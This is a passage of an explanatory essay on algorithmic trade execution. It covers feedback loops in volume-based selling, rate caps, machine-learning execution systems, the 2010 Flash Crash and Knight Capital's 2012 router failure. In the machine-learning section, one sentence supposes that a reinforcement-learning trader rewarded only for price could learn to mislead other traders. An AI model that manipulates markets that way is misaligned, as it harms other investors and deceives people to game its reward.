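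If volume rises eightfold, to 160,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm sells 14,400 a minute and finishes in about five minutes. Selling faster makes sense if volume has risen because many investors want to buy. But according to the regulators' report, as summarised by MarketWatch, high volume is an unreliable sign of liquidity when prices are volatile. The algorithm cannot distinguish buyers who want to keep the contracts from traders who are reselling them.

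The algorithm's own sales may also be the reason volume is high. Suppose it wakes once a minute, reads the past minute's volume and sells 9% of it. Each contract it sells then causes k contracts of trading over the next minute, counting the sale itself if it would not otherwise have taken place. Other trading stays at 20,000 contracts a minute. Then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (20,000 + k × this minute's sales)

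Each contract sold adds 0.09k contracts to the next minute's sales. If k is below 1/0.09, or about 11, each round adds less than the one before, and sales settle at 1,800 / (1 − 0.09k) contracts a minute. If k is above that, each round adds more than the one before, and sales grow without limit.

| Minute | Sales if k = 0 | Sales if k = 5 | Sales if k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
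| 2 | 1,800 | 2,610 | 4,230 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 2,970 | 7,510 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 3,140 | 11,940 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 3,210 | 17,920 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 3,250 | 25,990 |
| Time to sell 75,000 | 42 minutes | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |

A k of 12 is plausible because it requires only one sale and eleven resales. A fast market maker who buys a contract and doesn't want to keep it may sell it to another market maker within a second. Each resale counts as volume, even though no one has yet bought the contract to hold for long.

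The threshold for k is lower when there are several sellers. If three funds each sell 9% of volume, their combined share is 27%, and k needs to exceed only 3.7. BIS mentions the possibility of 15 POV algorithms running at once, each with a target of 10% of the market. If all 15 are selling, their targets add up to 150% of volume, and their own sales are enough to start the loop even if nobody resells any contracts.

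The model leaves out price, although a falling price could lower k by attracting buyers who keep the contracts, or could frighten those buyers away. In practice, k would change from minute to minute, other trading would not stay constant, and some reactions would take longer than a minute. Sales also cannot grow forever, because the order ends at 75,000 contracts. The condition shows when selling starts to accelerate but does not predict how far the price will fall.

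A POV algorithm buying during a crash also speeds up as volume rises, but its purchases support the price.

A TWAP order doesn't speed up, but its fixed pace can become too fast when buyers disappear. An implementation shortfall algorithm may sell faster when volatility jumps, as the formula for κ implies, and if many sellers do this at once, their sales can raise volatility further. By contrast, a higher estimate of price impact (η) makes the algorithm sell more slowly.

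### How a limit breaks the loop

A price limit stops the acceleration directly. Suppose the fund forbids sales more than 2% below the starting price. Once the price falls past that point, the algorithm stops selling, so it causes no further trading that could prompt it to sell faster. But other traders may keep selling, and the fund still owns contracts it wanted to sell.

A cap on the selling rate keeps higher volume from leading to more selling once sales reach the cap. If the fund allows at most 3,000 contracts a minute, then even with a k of 15, sales rise from 1,800 in the first minute to 3,000 in the second and stay there. The order takes 26 minutes instead of seven.

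The cap has to be a fixed number of contracts. Brokers such as Instinet also offer maximum-volume constraints on their TWAP, VWAP and shortfall algorithms, but a limit set as a share of current volume rises with volume, so it doesn't break the feedback loop. Checking child orders one by one would not help much, because the danger comes from the total amount at stake across all of them.

BIS warns that if many algorithms reach their limits and shut down at the same time, liquidity could suddenly disappear. It sees more promise in one-sided price controls, which stop an algorithm from chasing a price moving against it but let it continue when the price moves in its favour. In a crash, such a control would stop sellers and leave buyers in the market, which seems clearly better than stopping both.

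### What the trader still decides

People still choose what to trade, how much, and which algorithm to use. They also choose the algorithm's settings. For example, a customer placing an arrival-price order at Interactive Brokers, an online brokerage, chooses an urgency level from "Passive" to "Get Done", a maximum percentage of average daily volume, and start and end times. The customer also decides whether the algorithm may continue past the end time if the order is unfinished.

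Urgency is an everyday term for λ, the expected cost in dollars that a trader would accept to remove one unit of variance. Few traders could state that figure, but they usually know whether they are in a hurry.

A trader can also intervene while the algorithm is running. This was useful in March 2020, when currency markets became much more volatile. Algorithms generally coped well, and most providers told the BIS that the volume traded through their algorithms had more than doubled. But some of the more adaptive ones could not adjust fast enough, and people had to retune them.

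Some providers were giving customers more control during execution, while others were making more of the decisions themselves. One was considering a single algorithm for which the customer would set only broad objectives, such as size and urgency. This may suit customers who know little about execution, but it makes them more dependent on limits they cannot see. BIS found that providers typically described their built-in controls vaguely, and that it was often unclear who would pay if an algorithm malfunctioned.

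### What machine learning has changed

In 2020 the Bank for International Settlements found that firms made little use of machine learning in currency execution. They mostly used it between trades to tune an algorithm's settings. Firms found machine learning's decisions hard to explain and reproduce, which made testing difficult, and it had not yet performed much better than ordinary algorithms.

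The Royal Bank of Canada executes stock orders with a system called Aiden. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes its method as deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error and is rewarded for getting a good price relative to a benchmark. Aiden started with a VWAP algorithm, and the bank added one for arrival-price orders in 2022. The trade publication Verdict reports that the VWAP version processes more than 200 inputs. The bank also plans to use the technology for currencies and interest-rate products, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*.

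The customer still decides whether to buy or sell, how much, and by when. Aiden's neural network chooses the child orders within those limits. RBC's description gives no figures for how much this saves.

Researchers publish comparisons, mostly from simulated markets. In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) trained a program in a simulated order book that responds to its trades. The program learned from the shares it had left to trade, the price and the depth of the book, rather than starting from a formula for price impact. It outperformed standard approaches across several training set-ups.

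*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) tests a trading program in three increasingly complicated markets. The first contains only traders who act at random, the second adds tactical traders, and the third adds a strategic trader. The program learned to trade earlier or later depending on the market. But the main tests last only 150 seconds, a small fraction of the time a pension fund might take to carry out a large order.

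*RL-Exec* (2025) reports beating TWAP and a version of VWAP on replayed Bitcoin data. The replayed orders are real, but the traders who sent them cannot respond to the program, so a replay is a poor test for the kind of loop described above. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) continues the work on new learning methods, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution* (2026) still treats the problem as a balance between market impact and price risk.

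These results make it plausible that learning improves the timing and placement of child orders. Better price prediction probably matters less for very large orders. Almgren and Chriss estimated that if each price change helped to predict the next, a seller could gain about $2,600 a day in their most favourable case. That gain did not grow with the size of the order, while a million-share sale in their main example costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

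Learning also makes an algorithm's behaviour harder to predict. It is possible to work out on paper when a 9% rule will start responding to volume that its own trades created, but not how a neural network with 200 inputs will behave. Its developers have to test it in simulations where other traders react, and hope that those reactions are realistic. A program rewarded only for good prices might also learn to mislead other traders, and *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines a related question. A price limit or a cap on contracts per minute works the same way whether a formula or a neural network chooses the orders, provided the network cannot override it.

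## The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are electronically traded futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Over the next 36 minutes, the E-Mini's price fell 5.1% and then rose 6.4%. At one point the Dow was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, and some shares traded for a cent.

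The standard account of the crash is a joint report that SEC and CFTC staff published that September. MarketWatch printed its summary. The report relies partly on early results from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), which studied the E-Mini using the CFTC's confidential trading records.

| Time | E-Mini futures | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund starts selling | The Dow is already down about 2.5% |
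| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls about 3% | SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, falls as much |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7%, to 1,056 | Many firms' trading systems are pausing |
| 2:45:28–2:45:33 | The exchange stops trading | Trading continues |
| 2:47:54 | The price is recovering | Accenture, a consulting firm, trades at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The fund finishes selling | Many stocks are still far from their usual prices |
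| 3:00–3:08 | The price is nearly back to its 2:32 level | Most stocks are back to normal |

### Thirteen minutes of selling

Investors had worried all day about European government debt. The euro began to fall sharply at about 1:00 p.m., and more NYSE stocks than usual hit the price limits at which automatic trading pauses. Early that morning, traders had nearly $6 billion of orders waiting to buy E-Minis. By 2:30 p.m. they had only $2.65 billion, less than the fund was about to sell.

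Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market. It was selling futures to hedge the stocks it owned against a further fall in the market. Its algorithm sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale was completed.

High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. Other buyers were investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs who bought futures and sold SPY or individual stocks. This arbitrage spread the selling to the stock market, as index arbitrage had in 1987.

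Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts by accepting posted bids instead of offering contracts and waiting for a buyer. They traded almost 140,000 contracts in all during those four minutes, and the higher volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster.

Few buyers now wanted to hold the contracts, so high-frequency traders sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The joint report compares this to a game of hot potato. By the end, the remaining bids were worth about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level.

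### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Its software stops matching buyers with sellers when waiting stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, would carry the E-Mini outside a range of six index points. The pause is meant to prevent a cascade of these orders. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the reopening price.

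Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund sold even faster than before because its algorithm was responding to the enormous volume around the low. It had sold about 35,000 contracts on the way down, at roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 on the way up in about five and a half minutes, at more than 7,000 a minute.

The recovery therefore depended on buyers, not on the fund ending its sales. Kirilenko and colleagues found that investors building lasting positions made net purchases of about 50,000 contracts during the fall and about 110,000 during the recovery.

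The pause probably helped bring these buyers back, and the joint report credits it with doing so. But lower prices would have attracted some of them anyway, and one episode is not enough to separate the two effects. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) mentions that the same mechanism had paused trading in the E-Mini several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

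Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that trading pauses as short as five seconds help mainly by giving slower algorithms time to decide on what terms they will trade. Five seconds is too short for a fund manager to reconsider a decision.

### How the crash reached individual stocks

Most stocks fell about as much as the index. About 86% of securities never traded 10% or more below their 2:40 price, according to the preliminary findings. The other 14% had a separate crisis that began at about 2:45 and worsened while the futures market was recovering.

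As a safety feature, many firms that normally quoted stock prices had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price move, so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed. When the systems paused, those people had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real, how much the firm had already lost, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of its trades. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

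Some firms then quoted wider spreads or smaller quantities, and a significant number stopped trading altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Handing control back to people was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many firms did it at once that most of the buyers disappeared.

Small investors' orders arrived just as these buyers were leaving. Brokers usually send such orders to wholesale dealers, who fill many from their own accounts, but on May 6 many of these dealers sent most or all of the orders on to the exchanges. Many of these orders were stop-loss orders that the falling prices had just triggered, and most such orders become market orders, which accept any price.

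Suppose a customer owned 200 shares of a $40 stock and had left a stop-loss order at $36. When the price reached $36, the broker's system sent an order to sell at the best available bid. If other sellers had already used up the ordinary bids, the best remaining bid might be one cent, and the customer would receive $2 for shares that had been worth $8,000 a few minutes earlier.

Bids of one cent existed because market makers had to quote both a bid and an offer at all times. In many cases the rule no longer limited how far the quotes could be from the market price. A firm that didn't want to trade could comply with a stub quote, a placeholder such as a bid of one cent and an offer of $100,000. Buy orders also reached the stub offers, and five securities, including Apple, traded at $100,000.

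About 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 were short sales, in which the seller does not own the shares and hopes to buy them back for less. In the next five minutes the proportion was about 90%. Lee, Cheng and Koh point out in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* that an experienced trader would be unlikely to sell short at a price near zero, since it has almost no room to fall. They infer that programs sent at least some of these orders.

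The exchanges' separate rules may also have made the crash worse. When the NYSE slowed trading in a stock, orders could go to other exchanges that had fewer bids. According to Lee and colleagues, Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 more than a minute after the NYSE slowed trading in it, and Accenture traded at one cent nearly two minutes after its slowdown. But 3M reached its low almost five minutes before its slowdown. Regulators heard both that the slowdowns drove buyers away and that they gave buyers time to return, and these three cases don't settle the question.

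Exchange-traded funds, such as SPY, were the most affected group, making up about 70% of the securities in which exchanges later cancelled trades. One possible reason is that dealers in these funds protect themselves by trading the underlying stocks, which was hard when they could not trust the stocks' prices.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every stock trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said of the 60% threshold that "it feels quite arbitrary".

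The customer with the $40 stock got his 200 shares back if they had sold for $16.00 or less each, but at $16.01 the trade stood and he lost nearly $4,800.

More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of the 2:40 price. The rest amounted to fewer than 40 million of about two billion shares. But they included many sales at badly depressed prices that the exchanges left in place, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Schapiro told Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices than had their trades cancelled. The interviewer mentioned listeners whose stop-loss orders had also left them with huge tax bills.

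Nobody seems to have added up these losses. The best-known figure comes from a speech, *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010). According to a summary of the speech by Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, the crash triggered $2 billion of small investors' stop-loss orders, which could have meant losses of $200 million. The $200 million is an illustration based on an assumed average loss of 10%.

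Cancelling trades also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought shares at 70% below their usual price and sold them a few minutes later, after the price had recovered. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase but not the sale, he would owe shares he did not have. Firms worried about this during the crash, which gave them a reason not to buy when buyers were most needed. Senator Jim Bunning, who had spent 31 years in the securities business, called the cancellations a bailout of sellers who had chosen to use market orders.

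Exchanges can reverse a stock trade, at least on the same day, but only at the expense of whoever was on the other side. No one cancelled trades in the futures market, where the rules for doing so were tighter and clearer.

### The same seller's earlier program

In the previous 12 months, only two programs had sold as many E-Minis in a single day, and one was the same fund group's. In that earlier sale, its traders entered some orders by hand during the day and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

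The market was also very different, which weakens the comparison as an argument for human judgment. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, told the Senate committee that the sale might have taken several hours at the 9% setting on another day. According to the trading records, an average of about 5,900 contracts changed hands each minute from May 3 to 5. At 9% of that volume, or about 530 contracts a minute, the fund would have needed roughly two hours and 20 minutes.

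On an ordinary day, the 9% rule would have sold more than twice as fast as the earlier program, and the unusual volume on May 6 multiplied that speed by about seven. Most of the difference between the two sales came from a rule that responded badly to unusual conditions. A person might have noticed those conditions and slowed down, and so might the algorithms from the earlier sale, since they took price and time into account. We can't tell from these two sales whether human judgment or the better algorithms mattered more, but a fixed limit on contracts per minute would have prevented the rapid selling without either.

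People also made the important decisions on May 6. Someone chose the 9% setting, left out a price limit and started the program on a bad afternoon for a large sale. A person had time to stop it, since the program ran for thirteen minutes before the market reached its low and another five minutes afterward. The joint report does not explain why nobody intervened.

### What the high-frequency traders did

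Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's audit trail for May 3 to 6, which records every trade in order, the second it occurred, the accounts on both sides, and which of them traded aggressively. They sorted the 15,422 accounts that traded on May 6 by behaviour because E-Mini traders have no official titles such as market maker.

| Class | How an account qualified | Accounts on May 6 | Share of volume, May 3–5 | Share of volume, May 6 |
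|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active of the accounts that bought and sold all day but held little | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | The other accounts of that kind | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Ended the day with net purchases of at least 15% of what they traded | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | The same, but with net sales | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
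| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else who traded at least 10 contracts | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

They classified the first two groups using only trading from May 3 to 5, so a high-frequency trader would stay in that group even if it behaved differently during the crash.

During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought. Fundamental buyers took only 49,665 of these. Opportunistic traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, took about 31,400, and the other three groups together took roughly 2,500. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

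To find out whether the fast traders changed their behaviour, the researchers estimated how their holdings moved from one second to the next:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ βᵢΔp(t−i) + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, Δy is the change in y over one second, and Δp is the price change in ticks. A tick is the E-Mini's minimum price step, a quarter of a point. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group gets rid of its holdings, and βᵢ measures how it responds to a price change i seconds earlier. α is a constant, and ε is the part of Δy that the equation doesn't explain.

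In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by a tick than when it did not move. Market makers sold about 14 more, as expected of traders who supply liquidity. High-frequency traders also reduced their holdings by about 0.5% each second, a rate that would halve them in a little over two minutes.

The researchers then tested whether these numbers changed while prices were falling on May 6. They changed for market makers, but hardly any of the changes for high-frequency traders were statistically significant. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded much as they always had.

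This is good evidence against the idea that the fast traders suddenly and drastically changed how they traded. It is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because estimates from 13 minutes of volatile trading are imprecise. The data cannot rule out an increase or decrease of about 40% in the traders' immediate response to a price change.

Ordinary trading can do damage in a thin market. Suppose only 100 contracts remain on the bid at 1,000.00, and more selling is coming. A fast trader sells 100 contracts to those last bidders and immediately bids for 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, he buys the contracts back a quarter of a point lower and makes $1,250. The price would probably have fallen anyway, but a slower market maker who was still bidding 1,000.00 takes the loss.

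From May 3 to 5, high-frequency traders often bought the last contracts available at a price just before it rose. They made 34% of all aggressive purchases, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price increase and only 15% of those in the first 100 at the new price. On a calm day, such trades bring a price change forward by a few milliseconds. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that in a falling market, such trades use up bids faster and make slower market makers less willing to stay in the market, which pushes prices down further.

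Both the 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, and the 2014 version concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The 2017 journal version, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, no longer states this in its abstract or conclusion. It warns that prices and holdings influence each other, so its equation cannot show which caused which. But it still reports that high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the trading pause, as prices fell significantly further, while market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

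The earlier verdict seems right given those facts, though nobody can say how much worse the fast traders made the crash. They cushioned the first few minutes by buying 3,300 contracts, then sold most of them at a much worse time. Schapiro was more critical of their role in the stock market. According to ICI's *SEC Chairman*, she said that high-frequency traders accounted for half of the market's volume, took liquidity instead of providing it, and had a very profitable day.

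### Was the large sale really to blame?

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected to the joint report's emphasis on the fund's order. It argued that the order was a legitimate hedge and only a small part of the day's trading, and that the fund sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising.

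These points are accurate. The order came to about 1.5% of the E-Minis that traded during the day session, but most of that volume was traders passing contracts to one another, so the percentage is a poor measure of the order's effect. The fund's 35,000 contracts were about 42% of fundamental sellers' net sales during the fall, and roughly equal to the amount by which those net sales exceeded fundamental buyers' net purchases. Prices probably would not have fallen as far without them. CME also had an interest in defending both its market and a customer.

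Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the algorithm never traded aggressively and only offered contracts to willing buyers, which would make it a less likely cause. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the fund's own trades and found that half of its orders were market orders.

#### Order-flow toxicity

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) looked for the cause in the hours before the sale. They argued that order flow had become toxic, meaning that market makers were increasingly likely to be trading with people who knew more than they did. Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into n buckets of equal volume V and averages the imbalance between buying and selling:

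VPIN = Σ |V(buy) − V(sell)| / (n × V)

If aggressive buyers account for 7,000 of the 10,000 contracts in a bucket and aggressive sellers for the other 3,000, the imbalance is 0.4. A high average suggests that market makers are accumulating positions they don't want and may soon withdraw. The researchers found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash, which fits the shrinking number of bids.

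Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash and that its apparent predictive power came mostly from a mechanical link with trading volume. The measure also depends on how one classifies trades as purchases or sales. If they are right, VPIN adds little to what the order book already showed at 2:30, when it had lost more than half of its bids.

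#### A broken link between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down. Without arbitrageurs, a large seller of futures can sell only to buyers in Chicago.

The order books at the low partly support this. The E-Mini had less than 1% of its morning bids left, while SPY still had about a quarter. But arbitrageurs told regulators they were still buying E-Minis and selling SPY or stocks at that point, and SPY had fallen more than 6%, slightly more than the E-Mini. The link between the markets may have weakened, but a good deal of selling was still passing from the E-Mini to SPY and stocks.

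There is a stronger case that fragmentation worsened the second crisis, in individual stocks. Ananth Madhavan (2012) found that trading in the exchange-traded funds that fell to stub-quote prices was relatively spread out among venues. Lee and colleagues simulated a market to study the crash and likewise blamed pauses that began at different times in different markets, along with too many traders following similar strategies. They found no direct link to high-frequency trading itself.

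#### The spoofing case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so they rarely traded. Other traders who saw the orders might expect heavy selling and lower their own prices, which allowed him to profit. According to prosecutors, on May 6 these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book.

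Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash.

Sarao may have contributed to the crash by discouraging buyers while bids were already disappearing. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The fund was also selling about 20 times as much, and its orders actually traded.

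Kirilenko and colleagues' study cannot show how much Sarao contributed to the crash, because its audit trail data include only completed trades. Sarao meant to cancel his orders before anyone could trade against them, and orders cancelled that way do not appear in the data.

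## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in 2012

At 9:30 a.m. on August 1, 2012, an order router at Knight Capital, a brokerage firm in Jersey City, started buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. The trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The cause of the loss is clear, unlike the causes of the 1987 and 2010 crashes, which people still debate. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to changes that Knight made to one program between 2003 and 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

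Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. It was best known for carrying out small investors' trades for online brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). Its order router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues.

### Four changes to one router

The NYSE started the Retail Liquidity Program, a new way to trade small investors' orders, on August 1, less than a month after the SEC approved it. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part, and intended it to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code.

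On July 27 Knight began copying the new code onto SMARS's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, so it still had Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

This fault would have been minor without a change Knight made in 2005. Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order, and stopped once the order was complete. Knight wanted to use the counter elsewhere, so it moved it to an earlier point in the router's code. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterwards.

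| Year | What Knight did | Why it was harmless alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers | No order started it, and its counter still worked |
| 2005 | Moved the counter without retesting Power Peg | Power Peg was idle |
| 2012 | Reused Power Peg's flag | A server with the new code no longer had Power Peg |
| 2012 | Missed one of eight servers | With a new flag, nothing would have started Power Peg there |

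Undoing any one of these changes would have prevented the loss. For example, a working counter would have stopped Power Peg once it had traded the number of shares ordered, even if it had started by accident.

Tests limited to the functions in use would have revealed no fault in 2005, nor would tests of the new code on any of the seven updated servers in 2012. The SEC points to retesting Power Peg in 2005 and having a second technician review the 2012 installation as simple checks that might have worked. In *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, SEC chairman Schapiro attributed the failure to "basic technology 101 issues", though she acknowledged that pressure to launch new products quickly may compete with careful testing.

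### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares of a $20 stock, and the order goes to the eighth server. The customer and prices are invented, but the steps follow the SEC's account.

1. The order qualifies for the NYSE's new program, so it reaches SMARS with the flag set to "yes". On the other seven servers, this would start the new code. On the eighth, it starts Power Peg.
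2. Power Peg sends a child order, which buys 100 shares.
3. The program should now subtract 100 from 500, but the counter is no longer there to do it. Power Peg sends another child order as if it had bought nothing.
4. After five trades, the customer has 500 shares. Another part of Knight's system records the order as complete, but SMARS never receives that information.
5. Power Peg keeps buying. The additional shares match no customer's order, so they go into an internal holding account, the 33 Account, and Knight has to pay for them.

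The average trade that morning was for about 100 shares. If all the affected orders had run for the full 45 minutes, each would have produced about seven trades a second. The customer's order would have been complete in less than a second, and by 10:15 Knight would have bought about 1.9 million shares to fill it.

### What 212 small orders became

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74, it owed about $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold short.

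| | Total | Average per customer order |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 19,000 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 1.9 million |
| Position, bought and sold short | $6.65 billion | $31 million |
| Loss | $460 million | $2.2 million |

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, but only about $115 per trade, less than the clerk's $312.50 mistake in the 1970 example. By the stakes-first principle, routing small investors' orders was a good job for a machine, because each order was low in stakes and easy to check. The loss came from the combined stakes of many trades, which the router made at about 1,500 a second.

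A general rise or fall in the market would have done Knight little harm, because the value of the shares it owned nearly matched the value of those it owed. It lost about 7% of the combined position mainly because its own trades had pushed up the prices of stocks it then had to sell and pushed down the prices of those it had to buy back. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares of Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before, went above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

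Knight said that none of its customers had been hurt. Other investors who traded these stocks that morning got worse, or in some cases better, prices than they otherwise would have.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. Its annual report for 2012, *Form 10-K*, gives a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million including legal and professional costs.

### What people saw and did

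The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when Knight's systems began processing some orders for early trading, separate from the 212, and sending automatic e-mails about an error. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

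The e-mails were a missed opportunity to fix the problem before the opening, as the SEC says, but reading them might not have been enough. Someone would also have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight had stopped using it, and realise that one server could still run it.

At the opening, senior employees saw a large volume of positions build up in the 33 Account. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, a screen called PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alarm and did not display each account's limit, so users had to know the limits already. When trading was heavy, its figures were late and wrong. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

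The NYSE noticed the problem and contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, the exchange's chief executive told investors. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, also report that some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers. Traders at other firms were baffled that Knight had not switched the program off. One said that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him.

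Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system. SMARS normally carried about 1% of all trading in listed US stocks, so anyone who shut it down would also have stopped many legitimate orders. In 1987 Hayne Leland could stop his firm's futures sales with a few words because he was a partner. A technician at Knight would have needed similar authority or a rule to rely on.

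The technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. Because the trouble had started on the day the new code went into use, they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old version included Power Peg, and new orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so this often sensible repair meant that all eight servers could now run Power Peg. If incoming orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that started it rose from one in eight to all of them.

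The SEC does not say when Knight made this repair. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the NYSE was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it in the third, and about six times the average at its peak at 9:58. The late peak would fit a repair that spread the fault, though volume figures alone cannot prove that the repair did so.

### What a limit would have done

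Knight had set a $2 million limit on the combined value of the shares the 33 Account owned and owed. Nothing happened automatically when the account exceeded it.

Knight's combined position reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. If it grew evenly, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's limit in about 0.8 seconds. A limit that blocked further orders would have taken effect at that point.

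The same assumption applies to the larger limits in the table. The table's figures also depend on Knight always losing 7% of its position, which is probably too pessimistic, since smaller trades move prices less.

| Limit that stops trading | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | About $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | About $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | About $35 million |
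| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The positions probably grew more slowly at first, because volume was much closer to normal in the first minute than half an hour later. If they initially grew at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have reached $2 million in about eight seconds. At a hundredth of the average rate, it would have taken about 80 seconds. A person could hardly have noticed the problem, found its source and stopped the program in eight seconds.

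Knight could have set an automatic stop at a limit much higher than $2 million. The account temporarily held several kinds of positions, and a firm that handled a tenth of US trading might have gone over $2 million on ordinary days. Each false alarm would have interrupted customers' orders. A limit of $100 million would still have avoided more than 98% of the loss.

The limit had to apply to the sum of purchases and short sales, because the difference between them at the end of the 45 minutes was only $350 million, about a twentieth of the sum.

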